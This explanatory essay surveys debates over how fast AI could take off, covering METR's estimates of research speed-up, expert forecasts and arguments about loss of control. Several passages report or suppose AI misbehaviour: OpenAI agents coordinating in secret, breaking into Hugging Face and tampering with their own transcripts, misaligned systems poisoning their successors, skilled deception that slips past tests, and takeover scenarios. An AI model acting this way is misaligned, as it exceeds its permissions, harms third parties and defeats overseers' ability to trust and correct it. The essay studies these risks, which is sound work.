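People who make the best case for later dates agree that AI research is speeding up but dispute how much AI contributes and how far the gains will spread. Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but has since become more doubtful.

One of Tadepalli's objections is that METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but not in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, doubling the growth rate of experiment compute would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. AI would then account for less of the acceleration.

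Tadepalli also tests the claimed labour uplift by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. If a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, a team must be about 50 times larger to work seven times faster. So if AI made every researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its frontier models. OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40 percent of headcount or 30 percent of the team's compute, which implies an uplift of only about 1.3.

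That is far below the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI asked about using frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so its figure leaves out GPT-5.2's own contribution. Anthropic may also get more from its models. The true uplift is probably between the two, so forecasts based on the higher figure are likely to be too early.

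The most important objection for superintelligence is that METR studied only AI research. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher to lead quickly to AI that beats experts at everything. People with longer timelines often disagree, arguing that other fields need data that AI researchers can't produce alone. Tadepalli points out that nothing METR found at Anthropic bears on that disagreement. Someone can therefore expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 but superintelligence only years later.

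#### Real work inside the laboratories

Data from inside the companies also suggest later dates. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running trained models. On METR's tests, the best public models succeed about half the time on 27-hour tasks, which are roughly nine times as long as OpenAI's research tasks. If that ratio held, AI would manage real research tasks of any given length about 11 months after it managed METR's tasks of that length.

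Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds larger gaps at 80 percent success. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap means a delay of about 18 months at the current doubling time. If the gap is growing, as Naam also finds, the delay will be longer.

Naam's comparison is the best evidence that dates based on METR's trend are too early for ordinary research, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from scores on a capability index instead of measuring them directly. Some real tasks may be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of the tasks at every length had no solution, even a perfect system could complete only 80 percent of them. Neither company's data show how well Anthropic's models do on Anthropic's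 own research.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the most detailed forecast to check. It describes a takeoff during 2027, from full automation of coding to superintelligence. The forecasters have since explained that 2027 was their most likely year, while their median dates were somewhat later.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared AI 2027's numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which would move the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, with more data, they had raised the figure to about 75 percent, which by the same arithmetic would put the takeoff between August 2027 and autumn 2028.

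The scenario was too cautious about some things in 2026. In it, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In the scenario, AI also makes the leading company's algorithmic progress 50 percent faster in early 2026. Lifland and colleagues now calculate from METR's figures that AI's effect on the pace of progress is five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario overestimated progress on benchmarks and other measures, but if METR is right about Anthropic, it underestimated how soon AI would speed up research.

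Most other forecasts underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most. AI researchers did better but were also too slow. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and events they expected within six months took six to 18 months. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but AI solved such a problem in September 2026.

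Forecasters did much better on the economy. Most expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees there have been none. The biggest surprises were in work that a computer can check, so this record is stronger evidence that AI research will be automated early than that every other job will be.

#### Who changed their minds

Several forecasters have switched between earlier and later dates more than once. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) noted that AI could not yet do tasks that take people eight hours, as it might have in a very fast year. He found that progress was only somewhat faster than before. In 2026 he expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

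At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was late 2029. By April it was mid-2028, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. New models had kept up the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 percent time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. This second change was a judgement about what coding requires, not a measurement, and at a four-month doubling time it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

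In August the team added other methods. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers. Their forecast dates hardly changed until METR published its assessment in November. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines on the team, saw only a 50 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

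Christiano has changed his view more than anyone else in the older debate over takeoff speed. In 2022 he put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 25 percent. According to Mowshowitz, he told Patel in November 2026 that progress could soon become very rapid and that AI systems might take over within six to 12 months.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours within weeks, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In November METR's figure for the longest time horizon was 27 hours. METR measured it on new, harder tasks, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the original forecast now looks quite good.

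## Which claims do the schools now share?

The three schools now agree that a fully automated AI research loop could weaken human control over AI, and that outsiders need to see what happens inside the laboratories, but they don't agree that such a loop would lead to a fast takeoff. The forecasters who brought their dates forward in November 2026 agree with one another, but this is poor evidence that the schools have come closer together, because most of these forecasters already expected AI research to accelerate sharply once AI systems did all of it.

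In the table, "divided" means that a school accepts only part of a claim or that its members differ.

| Claim | Sudden-takeoff view | Fast continuous view | Normal-technology view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI far more capable than people is possible | Agrees | Agrees | Disagrees |
| Automating AI research could greatly speed up AI progress | Agrees | Agrees | Divided |
| An intelligence explosion could begin within a few years | Agrees | Agrees | Disagrees |
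| AI could go from human level to far beyond it in about a year | Agrees | Agrees | Disagrees |
| A single jump could be decisive, with little warning | Agrees | Divided | Disagrees |
| A fully automated loop could weaken human control | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| Outsiders need to see inside the laboratories | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |

### Two joint statements

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 signatories. Besides Hinton and Bengio, they include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Davidson and Eth also signed, but Yudkowsky, Soares, Narayanan and Kapoor did not. The signatures therefore show that eminent scientists and people inside the companies think an explosion is possible, but not that the schools agree.

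The signatories' firmest claim is that AI systems are on track to do most of the work of AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They say only that an intelligence explosion "could" follow, call the evidence preliminary, and give no probability or date. They leave open whether a shortage of compute, data or time would prevent it, and which research tasks will be hardest for AI. They also accept that AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, and that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. This last concession is close to the normal-technology view.

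The other statement does come from members of rival schools. In July 2025 some of the people involved spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a machine learning researcher, then drafted a joint article with Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen). The article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in Asterisk in November 2025 and lists eleven points of agreement. In the list, "strong AGI" means AI that can learn, adapt and work by itself at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything they do, faster and more cheaply.

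1. Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology.
2. Strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the next decade.
3. AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks.
4. In 2029 AI may still fail at everyday tasks, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived.
5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
6. Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend.
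7. Today's AI systems should not control critical systems or make important decisions.
8. Developers should disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should check them.
9. Governments need the expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
11. A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should look out for one.

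Points 1 and 4 have held up poorly. Under point 1, the group expected partial automation to speed up AI research, "but not dramatically so", and AI to remain mostly a tool that could not work alone for long. A year later, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, which counts as dramatic under the company's own safety policy. The best public models were completing half of METR's 27-hour tasks. AI has also behaved less like a tool than the group expected. In another case that Chan and colleagues describe, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation but coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The group was right, though, that AI would spread only gradually through the economy.

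Point 4 included a forecast that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, more than two years before that date, though one can argue about "independently" because people had posed the problem. One side has also largely abandoned its earlier dates for strong AGI. When the article appeared, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033. Lifland and colleagues now put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. The prediction about everyday failures, such as botching a flight booking, has held up better. So has point 3, as Anthropic's models already get close to full marks on many of its benchmarks.

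### Can AI leave people far behind?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they reject the idea of a scale of intelligence on which AI surpasses humans.

Their reason is that people owe their power more to tools than to brains. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. AI is another such tool, so the fair comparison is between AI alone and people working with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI alone would be more intelligent. They grant exceptions such as chess, where fast calculation matters so much that a human partner can do little better than defer to the machine, but they expect few in real work.

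"AI as Normal Technology" offers two predictions as tests: that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained human teams using simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Chance limits how well anyone can do at either task, and the paper argues that skilled people are already near that limit.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that size is also hard to define when comparing a person with a long, thin snake, but a jumbo jet is still bigger than a person. He also doubts that there is a fixed human level at anything. In the 1980s the best political forecasters were probably professional pundits. Superforecasters later outdid them, and teams with better software outdid the superforecasters, so it would be odd if today's best forecasters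 had reached the limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, which is named after their essay. They write that their theory predicts forecasters will improve as they get better tools, and that some of those tools will be AI. This is a fair answer about forecasting, but it fits mathematics less well, because AI has now solved mathematical problems that had defeated people with computers for decades. However, a computer can check a proof, as it can score a chess game, so mathematics may be another exception, and AI's success there doesn't settle how well it will forecast elections.

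### How fast can AI learn from the world?

A second part of the normal-technology case is that the outside world limits how quickly AI can improve. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and within a few hours it played better than any person. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, since better software lets them drive in more places and collect better data. That loop took more than two decades because every round had to be safe on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's progress in most important work to resemble its progress in driving. Much of what organizations know is unwritten, and they may not want to share it with AI companies. Testing a drug or an economic policy means experimenting on people, which societies rightly restrict.

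Alexander replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours. The two decades reflect how much data the AI systems of the time needed, and future systems could need far less. This argument works well for driving but badly for drug trials, where the delay comes from the time patients' bodies take to respond, so a quicker learner would have to wait just as long.

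AI research has fewer of these delays, and Narayanan and Kapoor's position on it has shifted. In the original essay, they allowed that recursive self-improvement might bring unbounded speed-ups in AI methods, but thought it more likely that automation would increase gradually. In the 2025 guide, they argued that their framework would hold even if AI improved itself, because the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI. They conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened.

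By July 2026 the footnote had become part of the thesis. In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He still argued that recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that can do all economically valuable work and superintelligence are four different things, and that none implies another. AI research might greatly improve a model's speed and efficiency, which computers can measure, while doing little for its creativity, which nobody knows how to test. He also pointed out that clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, no matter how clever the drug's designer is.

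In September, Narayanan responded to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI now does. He did not think they showed that an explosion was close. He expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people do the ill-defined work in between. He also warned that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He argued that AI makes this worse because everyone uses the same or similar models, so ideas become more alike. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published about six weeks later, counts against this argument about slowing progress, because it found that the models themselves were improving faster, as well as that researchers were busier. It counts less against his argument that people will still have work to do, since people at Anthropic still supervise most of the work closely.

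### Slow spread

The best-supported part of the case is that a new capability takes time to have large effects. Companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organizations have to change how they work, which takes longest. When electricity reached factories, owners at first just replaced the steam engine with it and gained little. Large gains came about 40 years later, after they had redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained people.

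Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in AI. A study from August 2024 found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Hospitals have good reasons to be slow to adopt AI. One widely used tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

The 2026 keynote adds that AI agents became far more accurate over about two years, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with a 70 percent success rate might succeed at the same 70 percent of tasks every time, so a business can use it for those. Or it might fail at any task, without warning, three times in ten. Both agents would usually get the same benchmark score. Narayanan also estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. If AI did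 that third instantly and the rest took as long as before, engineers would work one and a half times as fast.

Alexander objects that bold users determine how fast AI is adopted, and cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor question what such figures measure. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but often to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

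Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about hospitals. But Alexander's main point is about AI companies, where an explosion would start. These companies have expert staff, little regulation and immediate access to the newest models. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay the effects on the rest of the world, but couldn't by itself prevent the acceleration.

### One jump or a steep climb

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, and unlike Yudkowsky, the *AI 2027* team expects automation to increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement switches on. Alexander writes that there are "no discontinuities in our model", only curves that grow very fast. But Narayanan and Kapoor take "gradual" to mean that people have decades to adapt, while the *AI 2027* team considers it compatible with superintelligence a few months after research is automated.

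Christiano still holds the fast continuous view, but his reported warning in November 2026 that AI systems might take over within six to 12 months brings him much closer to Yudkowsky on urgency. The warning does not imply that one jump will decide the outcome, because many small steps can also fit into a year. He never ruled out a jump, however, and during the older debates he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, which is why his school counts as divided on that claim.

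In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers train AI systems instead of designing them, so they cannot choose the systems' goals. In their view, a superintelligence with goals different from ours would have uses for the resources that people need to live, and it would win any conflict over them. None of these steps requires an intelligence explosion, so the conclusion would be the same if superintelligence took 30 years of steady work. Yudkowsky and Soares compare their prediction to saying that an ice cube in hot water will melt, which doesn't require knowing the path of each molecule.

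They think that AI could improve itself explosively, and they consider the danger close enough to call for an international halt now. But readers can expect either a fast or a slow takeoff whether or not they accept the book's argument, so support for the book is not support for the claim that an explosion would be sudden.

### Control, and a view from outside

The schools disagree most about how hard it is to control AI in general. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control it with audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs, and that doing so does not seem particularly hard. *AI 2027* agrees that such methods help with weaker systems but expects them to fail against superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares have no confidence in them once AI is far more capable than people.

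All the schools worry about a closed research loop, in which AI does the research without people. Chan and colleagues explain that people who no longer do the research lose both the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them, while a misaligned system could tamper with its successors. Narayanan considers it good that the remaining human work slows research down, because people exercise control through that work. He writes that this balance "can break" under full recursive self-improvement, which he calls a more important and practical target for regulation than limits on computing power. He also quotes a September 2026 OpenAI statement that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe, and that people could otherwise lose practical control over AI development.

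The schools also agree that outsiders should be able to see what happens inside AI companies, because the most advanced systems are first used there. Asterisk's joint article supports audits, public reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and its contributors want these even if no explosion ever comes. Chan and colleagues want companies to report standard measures of automation to governments. The halt that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would need even more intrusive inspection, including international monitoring of large collections of chips.

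### Researchers outside the three schools

Narayanan, Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo are unusually committed to their positions. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with people who mostly have not staked their reputations on a position. Of the 182 researchers invited, 25 were interviewed in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were at universities, three elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

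The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research, whether an explosion would follow, whether companies would release the systems involved, what the risks were and what might reduce them. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 cited technical limits as a reason to doubt explosive growth. At least 11 people must therefore have considered automated research a top risk while doubting that it would cause an explosion. Many of these researchers worried that it would make every other risk arrive sooner.

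Most company researchers saw a clear path to automation through steady improvements. University researchers were more divided, and several thought the field still needed fundamental breakthroughs. To explain the split, company researchers said they had watched sceptical arguments fail year after year, while one academic said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies have investors to impress, and some company researchers acknowledged that believers are more likely to join companies.

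Opinion was also split on "red lines", fixed limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers, but almost all favoured some form of transparency. Twenty gave a clear view on whether companies would release systems able to speed up AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep such systems to themselves, and four expected a public release.

Field and colleagues' sample is too small and selective to measure opinion across the field. They found participants partly by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and partly through personal contacts, so people who took the subject seriously were more likely to be included. They also used an AI model to classify some of the answers. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave, though these predate the acceleration of 2026.

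Larger surveys suggest a more even split. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question concerned the argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. A little over half of those who answered gave the argument at least an even chance of being broadly correct, compared with about half in 2016. That is a lot of support for such a dramatic claim, but far from a consensus. The question covers technology in general and assumes that AI already does nearly all the research, so the answers don't show when respondents expect such a speedup.

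### How deep does the agreement go?

Some of the apparent agreement comes from using the same words for different things. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean years of progress in months or less. Field and colleagues told their participants that it meant exponential growth that eventually needs no human involvement. Such growth could in principle be slow. Smith describes AI that becomes "godlike nearly instantaneously" once it crosses a threshold. The takeoff in *AI 2027* lasts months, so it easily fits Chan and colleagues' definition but hardly fits Smith's description.

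"Recursive self-improvement" has an even wider range of meanings. Narayanan points out that it could mean a model that tries thousands of small changes and keeps the ones that work, which he considers little more than an old technique for tuning software. It could also mean AI replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve it. A company that had achieved only the first could announce "recursive self-improvement" and let the public believe it meant the second.

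Both sides in the Asterisk article can agree that "strong AGI" in the next decade would not be normal, but they disagree about how it would arise. The *AI 2027* team expects a company to build it in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think it can only emerge through long interaction with the world, which would limit its pace. The *AI 2027* team therefore treats the statement as a warning, while for Narayanan and Kapoor it describes a world in which their theory has failed.

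The word "could" covers more disagreement than any of these. Someone who gives an explosion a 5 percent chance and someone who gives it 95 percent can both sign a paper saying that it could happen. Even people who take an explosion seriously often give it modest odds. Davidson and Houlden gave about a 20 percent chance of ten years of progress in one year, starting from full automation, and Lifland gives a 30 percent chance of superintelligence within a year of automated coding. Those odds are frightening for an event of this size, and they are good grounds for signing, but both are below 50 percent.

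Many of the documents also share authors. Chan and colleagues argue that unautomated tasks need not prevent an explosion, relying on a study that two of the signatories, Davidson and Anton Korinek, co-wrote. The figure for how much of Anthropic's code AI writes comes from a report that Clark co-wrote. Seven signatories and David Krueger, who co-wrote the interview study, also co-wrote an earlier article that the paper cites for the risk of human extinction. This overlap is normal in a small field and doesn't make the claims wrong, but it means that four such publications can't be counted as independent opinions. The Asterisk article is better evidence of agreement, because its contributors had spent months arguing against one another in public.

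Commercial interest is harder to judge. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 458* that Anthropic and its peers "might soon" build a system able to develop its own successor, which would transform the economy, and this forecast appeals to investors. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that the laboratories have to raise another $20 billion every year and manage expectations accordingly. But Clark also writes that it would be "hubris or insanity" to think the technology carries no risk, and regulators can hold OpenAI to its statement on autonomous self-improvement. Because company forecasts of rapid progress can help raise money, they deserve some skepticism, though warnings that could cost the companies money deserve less.

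The schools disagree about a fast takeoff. Two of the three think it is a serious possibility, though they differ on whether it would come as a jump. The third rejects it but admits that recursive self-improvement is the development most likely to prove that school wrong. In an introduction to Naam's sceptical essay, Smith calls belief in a fast takeoff "widespread" among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and safety people, which is accurate if "widespread" does not mean general.

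## Does the case for safety work depend on a sudden explosion?

Most of the case for safety work doesn't depend on a sudden explosion. Christiano, the best-known critic of the sudden-takeoff view, has long argued that people could permanently lose control of AI even if progress is gradual. But some arguments get weaker if there is more time. To find out which, we can suppose AI takes five years to go from human level to far beyond it, and check which premises still hold.

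### Only one chance

People often associate a sudden takeoff with the argument that humanity will get only one chance to make superhuman AI safe. It has four premises:

1. At some point, AI systems will be able to take control from people if they try.
2. From then on, safety depends on what those systems aim for, because people can no longer stop them.
3. If they do take control, the loss is permanent, so nobody can learn from the mistake and try again.
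4. Tests on weaker systems, which could not take over, are not a reliable enough guide to what the stronger ones will do.

None of these premises is about speed. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, says the argument does not require AI to win instantly. One of his examples is the German invasion of France in 1940. The army crossed the border one battalion at a time, so the French could watch and learn. But the French had spent years building the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts with a gap at the Ardennes forest, and they could not close the gap before the next battalion arrived.

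The loss of NASA's Mars Observer probe in 1993 also supports the fourth premise. NASA lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve and built up during 11 months in zero gravity, conditions that no test on Earth had fully reproduced. Tests of AI have a similar gap. A safe test has to use a system that couldn't take over, and a capable system may work out that it couldn't. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

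The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) that having only one chance doesn't make failure likely. For example, anyone who drinks from a bottle of water has only one chance to be right that it isn't poisoned. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, such as the Moon landing, because they can practise in safer conditions that are similar enough. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise. Yudkowsky's examples show that careful people can fail at a first attempt, but not how often they do, because he chose cases that had failed.

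#### Learning from weaker systems

A five-year takeoff would leave more time to study each system before a stronger one arrived. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, readers quote Christiano's view that we can learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error. They also quote Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, who expects some systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it. This has already happened. According to Chan and colleagues, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

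Catching clumsy deception is useful, but it doesn't show that people could catch a skilled deceiver. If developers train away every kind of deception they detect, they could also end up with systems that still deceive in ways their tests miss. Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker systems, but doubts that they can learn enough. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that he didn't consider any of the problems impossible to solve with a hundred years and unlimited retries. More time would therefore help even on his view, though five years may not be enough.

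The essay *The Problem* assumes that AI with human-level generality will probably lead to superintelligence quickly. One commenter asks whether three years of work on near-human systems would change the conclusion, and seems to doubt it. The answer depends on how quickly new problems appear and how quickly people can fix them. Five years is a long time if a typical problem takes a month to fix, but not if it takes a decade.

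#### One system or many

Carlsmith also distinguishes four situations in which AI systems could take control. The last column of the table shows how each applies to a five-year takeoff.

| Situation | What would have to happen | Effect of a five-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| One system could take over alone | That system tries | Less likely to arise, because other AI systems and defences have time to keep up |
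| Several systems could take over together | They all try, and manage to coordinate | Could still arise, because people may rely on AI systems to restrain one another |
| Several systems could take over by seeking power separately within a short period | They act at about the same time | Could still arise, for example if a war gives them all an opening |
| Several systems could take over by seeking power separately over a long period | People fail to correct one attempt before the next | Less likely to arise, because people have longer to recover between attempts |

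The idea of a single chance fits the first row best. Slower progress makes that situation easier to avoid, but it could also give people time to put AI systems in charge of armies, cybersecurity and much of the economy. Those systems might then be able to take over together, even if none could do so alone.

Success with the first dangerous system would not be enough either, because others could follow. If ten such systems each had an independent 5 percent chance of turning against people, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40 percent, whether they arrived over one year or five.

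### What speed adds to the danger

Chan and colleagues describe three ways an intelligence explosion would increase risk. Society could have too little time to adapt, people could lose oversight of AI research, and one company or state could become too powerful for others to restrain.

#### Too little time to adapt

Lack of time matters most where AI can speed up a threat more than the defence against it. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both mostly digital, so defence might keep pace with attack. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient. If AI cuts vaccine design from six months to a week, but production and distribution still take a year, the total wait falls only from 18 months to a little over 12.

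A five-year takeoff would give governments time to build factories, stockpile equipment and pass laws. That would make a big difference, but only if they used the time to prepare.

#### Flaws that pass from one system to the next

If people lose oversight, a flaw could spread through several generations of AI. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors. This argument assumes that AI systems do most of the work of building new ones, that at least one has a flaw it can pass on, and that nobody finds the flaw in time. A longer takeoff makes only the last assumption less likely to hold.

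For example, suppose a thorough investigation takes six months and has a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden flaw. A one-year takeoff leaves time for two investigations, and the chance that both miss the flaw is 49 percent. A five-year takeoff leaves time for ten, and the chance that all of them miss it is about 3 percent. But this assumes that the investigations are independent. If they all use a method that can't detect this kind of flaw, doing more of them doesn't help.

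Five years would therefore help only if people kept looking for flaws and had methods good enough to find them. If an AI company let its systems do all the research and check the results, a flaw could survive a slow takeoff too.

#### A small lead that becomes decisive

Chan and colleagues also warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. This could happen only if rivals couldn't catch up or copy the technology in time, and if the lead were large enough for the state to overpower them.

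Speed affects both conditions. Suppose a takeoff brings as much progress as ten years at the old pace, spread evenly over its length. If it lasts one year, a state's three-month lead equals two and a half years of progress at the old pace. If it lasts five years, the same lead equals only six months of progress at that pace. This argument is therefore much weaker if takeoff is slow, although six months of progress could still be decisive in some areas, such as cyberattacks.

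Two related dangers depend less on speed. A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead may attack first, even if the expectation is wrong. And if governments gradually automate their armies and civil services, someone who wants to seize power will need the cooperation of fewer people.

#### What could reduce these risks

Chan and colleagues stress that none of these effects is certain. AI could also speed up safety research and help governments respond faster. If the technology spreads quickly, no company or state might keep a decisive lead for long. Better AI could make the world more stable in areas where it helps defenders more than attackers.

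These are good reasons to doubt that an explosion would have to end badly, but they don't remove the problem of oversight. AI can speed up safety research only if people can trust the systems that do it, or can check their results. Wide access to AI can preserve checks on power, but it can also make misuse easier.

### Danger without a jump

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that misaligned AI would be dangerous if it became powerful enough, however quickly it got there. Christiano describes a different route to disaster, which starts with AI systems that seem to do their jobs well.

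*What failure looks like* (2019) calls a sudden takeover by a malicious AI system a stereotype and says failure probably won't look like that. One alternative is a slow decline in which AI gets very good at improving whatever people can measure. For example, a police force might reward its AI system for reducing reported crimes, which the system could do either by preventing crime or by making crimes harder to report. If governments and companies used many such systems, official results could keep improving while people's lives got worse.

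The other possibility is that training produces systems that try to expand their own influence. They could behave well while that was useful to them, and then cause a sudden breakdown. A catastrophe can therefore be sudden even if the progress leading up to it took many years.

People might not be able to reverse course once they noticed the problem. Christiano said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that people would have no good alternative to the AI systems they relied on, and that the systems would be powerful enough to stop them. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, he said the most likely dangers involve a world where very few people understand the most important areas of work.

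This argument depends on AI systems becoming much more capable than people and taking over most important work, but not on this happening quickly. A slow transition might even make people more willing to hand over control, because each step would look safe, but it would also give them more chances to stop. In 2022 Christiano put the risk of losing control of the future to AI at about 20 percent, which is far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty but still extremely high for a risk of this kind.

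### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because they need human work and cooperation.
2. AI becomes a better or cheaper alternative in almost every role.
3. Competition pushes companies and governments to use it, and those that refuse fall behind.
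4. Institutions then have less reason to serve people, who also have less power to influence them through work, spending and voting.
5. A loss of influence in one area makes it harder to resist in the others. Companies that earn more from AI, for example, can spend more on lobbying for laws that favour it.

When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, about 60 percent of American output went to workers, a share that had been fairly stable for over a century. If an economy grew tenfold while this share fell to 6 percent, workers would earn as much as before. But if most other income went to AI companies and their machines, businesses would have much less reason to make what workers want.

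Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people still have money but have lost influence. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, people can't afford basic necessities because AI systems can put land and energy to more profitable use. Aligning each AI system with its owner's wishes would not prevent either outcome, since a company can get exactly what it asked for and still help push people out of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this.

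Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out organized resistance. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe how each loss of influence leads to more, but not how a loss can provoke people to fight back. He thinks such conflict could change or reverse the trend long before people lost control. He also thinks the mere anticipation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a social singularity.

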